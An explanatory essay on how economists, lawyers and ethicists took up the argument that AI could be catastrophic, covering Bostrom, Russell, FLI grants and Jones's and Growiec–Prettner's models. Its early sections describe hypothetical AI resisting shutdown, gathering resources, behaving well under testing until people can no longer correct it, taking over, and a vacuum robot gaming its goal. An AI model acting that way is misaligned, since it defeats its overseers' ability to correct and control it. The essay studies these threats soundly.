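# How economists, lawyers and ethicists took up and changed the argument that AI could be catastrophic

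## The catastrophic-risk argument and how it reached other disciplines

The catastrophic-risk argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a very capable AI system, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could kill humanity or permanently take control away from it. The proposed remedy is to learn in advance how to build systems that do what people want. A small circle of philosophers, computer scientists and writers on internet forums developed the argument between roughly 2000 and 2014. Economists, lawyers and ethicists have since taken it up, and most have changed it.

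The worry is older than the circle. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that as machines grew more efficient, they might come to dominate people. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, and so on. Neither man started a research programme on the danger.

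### The argument as its first community made it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the worry into a research problem. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could kill people out of indifference, without hating them, because it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

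Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its standard form in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom started from the claim that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a highly intelligent system could have making paperclips as its only goal. He added that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones. Whether a system's goal is to make paperclips or prove theorems, it is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, keeps that goal intact and gathers resources. Bostrom then argued that the first system to far surpass human abilities might gain an advantage that nobody could contest. If these claims hold, building such a system carelessly ends badly by default, even if nobody involved intends harm.

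Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made the case in terms that computer scientists already used. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he argued that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the other variables to extreme values. A variable that the objective leaves out has a weight of zero, so the system will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain in a variable that counts. For example, if a self-driving car's objective is arrival time alone, the passenger's comfort has no weight.

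Opponents describe the argument in much the same way. Émile Torres worked on AI safety for years before becoming one of its fiercest critics. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres summarised the catastrophic-risk argument for Hendrix (2024) as the belief that a superintelligence with misaligned values would, by default, inadvertently destroy humanity. People mostly agree on what the argument is but disagree about whether to believe it and which parts to keep.

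### Cause, scale, irreversibility, remedy

It has four pieces, and a person can accept some without the others.

The first part of the argument is the cause of the catastrophe, an AI system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, borrow an example from Russell's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, and it can also empty its dirt container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. The robot meets its specification perfectly, but its makers specified the wrong goal. The same mistake is harder to fix in a more capable system, because a system that chooses the best way to finish a task has reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including its owner's attempt to switch it off. Researchers call a system without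 this tendency "corrigible".

Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend, and to check that they do. It addresses catastrophes caused by AI systems that depart from those intentions, but not many other causes. An AI that obeys a dictator's every order is well aligned in this sense, so anyone who thinks the dictator is the main danger will want something other than alignment research.

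The argument also relies on scale, which puts alignment ahead of the many other things a government or foundation could pay for. An existential risk, as Bostrom defined it, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. "Catastrophic risk" is looser and covers harm on a very large scale, whether or not anyone survives it; laws that use the phrase set their own thresholds. Russell and colleagues compare spending on alignment to home insurance, which people buy although their house will probably never burn down. The spending is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds its cost, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *r* the share of that probability which the research removes, and *L* the loss. If *p* and *r* are both 1 percent and the loss is eight billion lives, the expected saving is 800,000 lives.

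The insurance comparison hides a difficulty with *r*. An insurer pays out after a fire whatever the owner did beforehand, whereas safety research helps only if it works. A large *L* makes up for a small *r*, but not for an *r* of zero. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, helped to fund the field's first open grant competition. It named the possibility that the research would contribute nothing useful as the grant's most significant risk.

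The case for doing safety research in advance rests on the risk that an AI catastrophe could not be undone. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technology, wrote in the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) that people learned to handle fire largely through mistakes, but that planning ahead is the better strategy for nuclear weapons and future strong AI. Bostrom argued more specifically that a system that is still weak, and understands that people would correct it, has reason to behave well until they no longer can, so a good record in testing might prove little. Courts, insurers and safety engineers, by contrast, learn from accidents. If they can keep doing so with AI, research in advance is much less urgent.

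The remedy, technical alignment research, follows less directly from the other three parts than its supporters once assumed. Someone can accept the cause, the scale and the irreversibility and conclude that companies should stop building such systems. Yudkowsky, who had done the most to start the field, took this position in 2023 when he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

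Another discipline that picks up an argument of this shape may adopt it, keeping the main parts and restating them in its own terms. In 2015, for example, the risk analyst Seth Baum proposed using fault trees to study how artificial superintelligence might come about. Fault trees are diagrams that engineers use to trace an accident back through the failures that produced it. Baum's proposal, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, still includes existential catastrophe among the possible outcomes.

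Dilution means that the argument survives as one concern among many, or no longer specifies how large the harm would be or what would cause it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a definition that counts any project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A study of faulty medical software would qualify, and so would a study of how to keep control of a superintelligence. Both may be worth doing, but the definition gives no reason to do the second one first.

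Some people redirected the argument, keeping the alarm but changing the cause or the remedy. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson signed the AI safety community's open letter in early 2015 and was inspired by its success, according to the Future of Life Institute's report for that year. He then organised a separate open letter with other economists and business leaders about how AI would affect the economy and could worsen inequality. The warning about inequality did not depend on machines having the wrong goals. More than 1,000 people signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates.

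### The community that carried it

The argument spread along with a community that had unusual habits. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, is a critical study of that community by outsiders. It examines the community's epistemic culture, meaning the practices through which a group with shared values produces what it counts as knowledge. They describe a group that formed where several movements overlapped: effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations; and the study of existential risk. The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the issue, identifies with the AI ethics community, the researchers who study fairness, accountability and the present social harms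 of AI.

Ahmed and colleagues looked at four settings: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student could read the arguments on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, and then get advice on which job would do most to reduce the risk. AI Impacts, a forecasting project started by the MIRI researcher Katja Grace, tried to estimate when hardware would match the brain by comparing the two on a supercomputer benchmark. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* describes a competition run by the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI, or that a panel of proven forecasters found informative. FTX went bankrupt before the fund could pay.

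According to the abstract for a talk by Ahmed, published by Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, these practices link the community's moral convictions to its claims about the world, and its ideas keep circulating because its members work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and so escaped some of academia's burdens, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Those strengths presumably include peer review by people who do not already share the premises, which economists and lawyers could have provided.

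Ahmed also told Hendrix that some computer science professors used money from the FTX fund to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. They treated it as a grant like any other and didn't ask what project it was meant to support. Others outside the core told Ahmed that they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. A funded paper by an outsider is therefore weak evidence that the outsider found the argument convincing. The paper's assumptions and recommendations are better evidence.

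### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the priorities document

The community reached out to other disciplines. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for a three-day conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the institute, paid for it. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, thought the conference drew prominent people who had shown no earlier interest in AI safety and led many of them to take the subject more seriously.

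The Future of Life Institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which about 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories called the necessary research interdisciplinary and listed economics, law and philosophy before computer security and AI. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell signed, as did Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who has since often ridiculed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

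LeCun could sign because the letter describes the cause of the risk only mildly, doesn't mention extinction, and comes no closer to irreversibility than a reference to "potential pitfalls". The argument was thus first softened within the AI field, and this helped it win support. Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million because he saw leading AI researchers agreeing that safety mattered.

The letter came with the priorities document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which has a short-term half and a long-term half. The short-term half lists four topics for economists: forecasting which jobs machines will take, disruption in markets such as insurance and finance, policies to soften the damage, and better measures than GDP per person. It lists five for lawyers and ethicists: liability for self-driving cars, the trade-offs such cars must make, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional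 duties of computer scientists. A set of computer science problems follows.

The long-term half of the 2015 paper by Russell and colleagues, which contains the catastrophic-risk argument, has no heading for economics or law. Its four headings all belong to computer science: verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (making sure that a system which meets them does not misbehave anyway), security, and control. Law appears mainly as an illustration of how hard it is to specify values. Russell and colleagues remark that writing a whole body of law into a machine's objective is far beyond anyone's ability, and that the result would disappoint in any case, since lawmakers rely on human readers who already share the background values. The paper uses this remark only to explain an engineering problem, though it could also have opened a research topic for lawyers.

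Russell and colleagues are also cautious about the scale of the risk in the long-term half of their paper. Their plainest statement there that superintelligent systems might threaten humanity is a quotation from Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of AI. They also quote a 2008–09 panel of the main American AI association, whose members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do.

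An economist who read the document in 2015 would reasonably have concluded that the AI safety community wanted help with unemployment and would leave extinction to computer scientists. It would be unfair to treat every later paper on AI and jobs as a departure from the original argument, because its advocates had asked for such papers.

### Where the money went

The grants are a second measure of how much the community wanted from other fields. Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million, and in July 2015 the institute chose 37 of them to fund, using money from Musk and $1.186 million from Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the first round. The institute has put the total at $7.1 million and, in a later summary, at $6.5 million; the individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.70 million. Sorted by title and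 purpose, the awards divide as follows.

| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research in computer science | 25 | $4,031,833 | 60.1% |
| Bostrom's strategic research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22.4% |
| Law, policy and ethics | 4 | $558,892 | 8.3% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 3 | $268,980 | 4.0% |
| Training in rational thinking | 2 | $199,807 | 3.0% |
| Economics | 2 | $145,318 | 2.2% |

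The Future of Life Institute gave forty percent of its grant money to non-technical work, but more than half of that went to one centre for AI policy, headed by Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. The four grants in law, policy and ethics and the two in economics come to about $704,000, or 10.5 percent of the total. The economics grants funded a study of the best transition to an AI economy, by Michael Webb of Stanford, and a one-day meeting in Washington on the future of work. Peter Asaro of the New School received $116,974 to examine who should be responsible for harm done by autonomous systems whose makers could not predict their behaviour. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes Asaro's project in terms of shopping assistants and self-driving cars, without mentioning catastrophe.

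Some grants are hard to classify. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke, planned to combine philosophy and psychology in a system that could weigh rights, promises and motives as well as consequences. His grant and two others that aimed to build ethical principles into machines were worth $675,000 together, and counting them as ethics rather than technical work would double the outside disciplines' share to about a fifth. Owain Evans at Oxford started from mathematical models of preference used in economics and AI. He set out to correct their least realistic assumption, that people always choose what is best for them, so that a machine could learn human values from human behaviour. Both Conitzer and Evans wanted to use the tools of other disciplines, and neither was asking a philosopher or an economist to endorse the catastrophic-risk argument.

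Open Philanthropy supported this mixture because its staff thought the field was too young for anyone to be confident about which lines of research would matter once AI became dangerous, and they hoped to bring in experts from many backgrounds. In an April 2017 update, Open Philanthropy relayed the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. It believed the programme had made AI safety research look more legitimate, but said it was unsure how large the benefit was or how much of it to credit to its own grant.

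In January 2017 the institute held a follow-up conference at Asilomar in California and published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of participants. The second is a call for research funding on hard questions in "computer science, economics, law, ethics, and social studies". The twenty-first is that planning and mitigation must match the expected impact of risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". The open letter had left out the scale of the risk. The principles restored it under the heading "longer-term issues", in the same unranked list as privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons.

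### What would strengthen the case, and what would fragment it

All this outreach was meant to help technical alignment work, and whether it did depends on what counts as help. LeCun's signature and the professors' teaching leave show why new signatures and new journals are poor measures. A discipline helps if it gives people outside the AI safety community a new reason to accept one of the argument's four parts, and they can check that reason without trusting the community. It also helps if it supplies a method that alignment researchers use, or brings them money or legal backing they would otherwise have lacked.

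The argument that AI could be catastrophic fragments when people keep using the same words for different dangers and compete for the same funds and political attention to address them. It also fragments when groups stop reading each other's results even though they need them, or when lawmakers use the language of catastrophe for rules that do nothing to advance alignment.

The question is whether economists, lawyers and ethicists left technical alignment work with better arguments and more support than it had in 2015, or with more competing arguments and more competition for support. A discipline can adopt the argument's claims about cause, scale, irreversibility and remedy without helping alignment research, or change them and still help it. An economist who assumes all four claims and calculates from there has added a number, but no reason to believe the claims. A lawyer with no interest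 in alignment theory might propose a rule that would make carelessness so expensive that developers hire alignment researchers to protect themselves. The overall effect is hard to judge because nobody can observe how much alignment research there would have been if the argument had stayed among its first believers. The available evidence is how each discipline treated the four claims, who writes with and cites whom, and who funds the work.

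## Charles Jones puts a price on the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who models economic growth, came to the catastrophic-risk argument through AI developers, who were describing the technology as potentially more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Jones did some rough calculations out of curiosity and the answer surprised him.

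In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for fast growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumed that companies will build the technology anyway and asked how much to spend on making it safer.

Both papers use the value of a statistical life, which is what people or governments will pay to cut a small risk of death, expressed per life saved. If 100 people each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use about that figure when they set safety rules. A typical 40-year-old has perhaps 40 years left, so $10 million comes to $250,000 per remaining year. Average consumption in the 2024 paper is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

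### How much risk is fast growth worth?

In the simpler of the 2024 paper's two models, society chooses whether to run a powerful AI and for how many years. Each year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that there is no growth without the AI.

Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives put at risk. The growth is worth *g*, or 10 percent of a year's consumption. The expected loss from the risk is *δ* × *v*, where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should stop when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*, which here is 10. Today *v* is 6, but it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain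 from another purchase.

How fast *v* rises depends on the utility function, the formula that turns consumption into well-being. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, and *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For *v* to go from 6 to 10, that logarithm must rise by 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. At 10 percent growth a year, this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or 67 percent, so Jones's society accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction.

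Economists measure the curvature of utility with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When the coefficient is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. With a coefficient of 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57. Society then runs the AI for only 4.5 years and accepts a 4 percent risk. A coefficient of 3 reduces these figures to 2.4 years and 2 percent.

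The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5. That is below today's 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

In Jones's richer model, society faces the risk of extinction once instead of every year. It can grow at 2 percent a year without AI, or it can take the risk and, if it survives, grow at 10 percent a year forever. Jones calculates the highest risk at which the gamble is still worth taking. He also considers an AI that halves mortality, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and one that brings infinite consumption immediately.

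| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For people near the ceiling of well-being, even infinite consumption adds little. Longer life can add more, because its benefit, like the loss from extinction, is measured in years of life. With a discount rate of 1 percent and mortality of 1 percent, the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of good life. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. Fifty is three-quarters of 67, so a 25 percent chance of extinction cancels the gain. The table's figure is slightly higher because consumption also rises.

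Caring more about future generations can make the gamble more attractive. When Jones lowers the discount rate, giving the distant future much more weight, and assumes that AI halves mortality and brings infinite consumption, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. If AI does not reduce mortality, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent or less for coefficients of 2 and 3. Longtermists usually expect concern for the future to favour caution, but in this model it does so only if AI does not improve health.

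### What happens if society can wait

Jones acknowledges that the 2024 paper leaves out safety research, which might lower the risk while society waits. Tom Houlden added this possibility in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), a post written for effective altruists. Houlden also assumed 2 percent annual growth while the AI is off. That growth alone weakens the case for running the AI despite the risk. With near-logarithmic utility, the best time to run it drops from 37 years to 15. At a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, this lowers the total risk from about 31 percent to about 14 percent.

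He then considered a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI bringing 30 percent growth afterwards. The pause usually reduced welfare slightly, because it delayed the growth. It helped only when extra consumption stayed valuable as people got richer, and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. At best it raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent, and where it reduced welfare, the losses were around 0.4 percent.

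Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, and at first found that in most cases no pause was worthwhile. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had affected those results, and that after fixing it he did find worthwhile pauses. He doubts that waiting alone makes AI safer, and says a pause should come with investment in safety research. His model assumes, without specifying a mechanism, that each year of pause reduces the risk by 10 or 20 percent.

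### How much should society spend?

The 2025 paper brings in spending on safety directly. A person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of the period a catastrophe kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

where *u*(*c*) is well-being from consumption now, *V* is well-being over the rest of life, and *β* is a discount factor that makes the future count for slightly less than the present. One more dollar for safety costs *u*′(*c*), the well-being that the dollar would otherwise have bought. It lowers the risk by −*δ*′(*x*). At the best level of spending the cost and the benefit are equal:

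*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c* leaves *x*/*c* on the left. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *x*/*c* is the same as *s*/(1 − *s*), so

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *η*, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The risk is *δ*, and *v* = *βV*/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*) is the value of a person's whole remaining life as a multiple of consumption. In the 2024 paper, *v* was the value of one year of life. The three factors closely resemble those in the insurance comparison that Russell and colleagues made in 2015.

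Jones starts with values he regards as low. He supposes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level, so *η* is 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1 percent over two decades. Dividing the value of a life, $10 million, by consumption of $56,000 a year gives about 180. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 1.8 percent of its income on reducing the risk.

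In the full model's baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk. Each year's worth of GDP spent halves whatever is left of that removable part. The danger arrives after ten years, and Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP in each of those years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best level of spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

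Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. The zeros come from runs in which the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, either making spending five times less effective or cutting the risk to 0.1 percent is enough on its own to bring the best level to zero, by Jones's approximate formula.

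Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to make such sums seem less strange. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of them. Many AI experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.3 percent or higher. The comparison shows that rich societies will bear costs of this size, but Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

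Someone who cares nothing for future generations can accept this calculation, because the $10 million reflects what living people pay for their own survival. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make the political case for leaving the unborn out. They argue that democratic governments can't adopt the longtermist argument as policy, because it implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices to prevent extinction, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do. Cost-benefit analysis gave a useful second argument to a community whose case had rested heavily on the size of the future.

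### A problem with the baseline

The 15.8 percent does not fit the calculation at the start of the same paper, in which removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is about 118 percent of a year's GDP per person, or 12 percent a year over a decade. In the baseline, people pay more, 15.8 percent a year for ten years, but remove only a third of the risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. Each period of the model lasts ten years, with spending throughout, but Jones measures the value of remaining life in single years of consumption, so ten years of sacrifice count as one. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best level of spending then falls to zero at a risk of 1 percent and in most of the 10 million random runs. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. The best level reaches 8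 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent and returns to roughly 16 percent at a risk of 10 percent. The worked example gives 1.8 percent only if the spending lasts a single year; over ten years it gives about 0.18 percent a year.

So large spending can still be worthwhile, but only if the risk is closer to the 5 or 10 percent that AI researchers give in surveys than to the cautious 1 percent that was supposed to win over sceptics. Jones still calls for much more spending. In January 2026 he told Dave Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and put it at no less than 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

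### Growiec and Prettner's stricter answer

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, adopt much more of the original argument. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), they build on Bostrom's claims about the goals of intelligent systems and add that people will get no second chance after an AI takeover. They also consider an AI that starts out with the right goals but can't correct them when circumstances change, so that extinction comes decades later.

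Their probability of doom depends on four chances: that AI surpasses people at all economically valuable work (*p*₁), that it then takes over important decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are wrong (*p*₃), and that goals which were right at first can't be corrected later (*p*₄). The probability of doom is *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄. If each chance is one-half, this is 12.5 percent plus 6.25 percent, or about 19 percent.

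Growiec and Prettner then ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate if AI raised growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. In their baseline, with a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts an immediate one-off risk only if it is below 0.28 percent. Raising risk aversion to 2 cuts the limit to about 0.001 percent, and logarithmic utility raises it to 45 percent. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner wants it to be at least 196 years away.

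Most of the gap between these numbers and Jones's comes from the value of life. Jones chose his utility function so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Growiec and Prettner give life zero value at subsistence, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. They seem to have measured annual consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, and people that far above subsistence have almost nothing left to gain from growth in this model. Putting Jones's value of 6 into the same baseline raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

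The pair also calculate that the planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, even with logarithmic utility, which makes the planner relatively willing to take risks. They compare this with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and they call for immediate and substantial increases in alignment research. But the 87.5 percent figure is the value of removing the risk entirely. The model doesn't specify how much research spending would reduce the risk, so the calculation shows what success would be worth but not whether research can achieve it.

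### Does fear of extinction make people spend less?

The same two economists, Growiec and Prettner, argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that awareness of the danger may be self-defeating. They start by observing that people who might die soon have less reason to save. If *m* is a person's yearly chance of dying and *M* the yearly chance that humanity dies out, a selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*). Someone who cares equally about descendants, in a population of constant size, multiplies it only by (1 − *M*), because children replace individuals who die, but extinction ends the family line.

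A higher *M* therefore makes everyone more impatient, however much they care about their descendants. A benefit 50 years away keeps 95 percent of its value if the extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year, but only 36 percent if the risk is 2 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner infer from this that a greater threat weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it.

They allow one exception, for an intervention that people believe will lower the risk. That exception covers nearly everything the AI safety community wants to fund. The paper calculates discount rates but doesn't model a decision about prevention. In Jones's model, people do choose how much to spend on prevention, and doubling the initial risk raises the optimal amount from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of GDP. The paradox is more convincing for dangers that people think they can't influence. A high risk of nuclear war, for example, makes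 it less valuable to survive AI. The paradox is also a reason to tell the public what research could achieve as well as how bad things might get.

### What the models take for granted

Economists supplied the method in these papers, but for the probability of catastrophe Jones cites a survey, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, of more than 2,500 researchers. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The respondents had published in leading AI conferences and journals, so they were a much broader group than the AI safety community, but they were still giving opinions about an event without precedent. Jones gives readers who distrust those opinions no new reason to believe that the risk exists. The 10 percent growth that the 2024 paper weighs against the risk is just as uncertain, and economists such as Daron Acemoglu expect far less.

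Jones has even less evidence for the effectiveness of spending. His baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, but he offers no study of past safety research to support this and instead tries values from 0 to 99 percent. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised an "admirably bold paper" on a question that economists had not explored. He noted the huge uncertainty about its parameters but did not think a lack of data was a reason to abandon an important problem. That is fair, but the effectiveness of spending is both the parameter with the least data and the one that alignment researchers most need to defend.

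In *Existential AI risk*, a comment published in the same volume as Jones's chapter, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but doubts that it will. She uses asteroids, which could also wipe out humanity, as a test case. By her rough estimate, American spending of about $3 billion on asteroid defence reduced the chance of losing the country's population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 expected lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Voter opposition does not explain the low spending, since only 9 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should leave asteroid defence alone.

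Chevalier suggests that the public may value preventing extinction at less than the sum of the individual lives saved, or may be unable to judge small probabilities. She also contrasts AI with Covid, when people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens. A country that pays to prevent extinction by AI protects everyone, so other countries may leave it to pay alone. If it restricts AI instead, some may even develop the technology faster. This problem can't arise in Jones's model, because one representative person both pays and benefits.

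### Which parts of the argument survive

The 2024 paper identifies the cause of extinction most clearly, in its abstract, as a superintelligence misaligned with human values. By 2025 Jones was presenting two dangers. His slides from August of that year list "bad actors", who might use AI to design a lethal virus, before the superintelligence. The same formula applies to both dangers and to an asteroid. Growiec and Prettner focus on misalignment and leave deliberate misuse out of their calculation.

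Scale remains part of the argument throughout, but Jones changes what it means. He counts the deaths of people now alive and leaves out the lost future that Bostrom's definition includes. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though he concedes that many people would disagree. Irreversibility also remains, because the catastrophe happens once and nobody learns from it, so all the spending in the 2025 paper has to come beforehand.

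Jones leaves the remedy open. His *x* is any spending that lowers the risk, including alignment research, vaccines, inspections and the cost of slowing down. In the paper's last line, he asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research. He repeated the idea to Gilson and drew a comparison to the treaties and institutions that contain nuclear weapons. Growiec and Prettner adopt the argument more fully by naming alignment research as the remedy, but they rely on the AI safety community's claim that it is promising and do not test that claim.

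## Economists turn from extinction to growth, jobs and power

Charles Jones, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner are unusual among economists in treating extinction as a problem for economics. Most economists who expect AI to be powerful study what it will do to growth, wages and the distribution of power. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize for work on institutions and prosperity, thinks the fear of superintelligence draws attention to the wrong danger.

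### Acemoglu's case against the safety debate

In a 2021 article for the Washington Post, Acemoglu told readers to fear what AI already is and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". He worried mainly about lost jobs, but also mentioned surveillance and damage to democracy. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in the AI safety community, replied the same year in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He objected that a technology can do harm now and much greater harm later. Climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, but that is no reason to dismiss a warning about famine in 2100.

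Alexander also checked Acemoglu's evidence that AI was already doing harm. Acemoglu had cited a study he co-wrote as showing that firms cut hiring by about 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in their use of AI. The same study found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Mass unemployment from AI was therefore also a forecast in 2021, and Acemoglu could not fairly dismiss superintelligence for being one.

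By August 2024 Acemoglu had a better argument, which he made in *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, an essay for Project Syndicate that the Oman Observer reprinted. He began by objecting that the debate treats AI as a person. Anyone who thinks an AI system has a personality will want to give it good values, as the AI company Anthropic tries to do with a written "constitution" for its models. Acemoglu sees AI as a technology like any other, so he thinks what matters is who controls it, what they want and what rules bind them. No amount of research on car safety, for example, would have stopped the driver who used a car as a weapon at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017.

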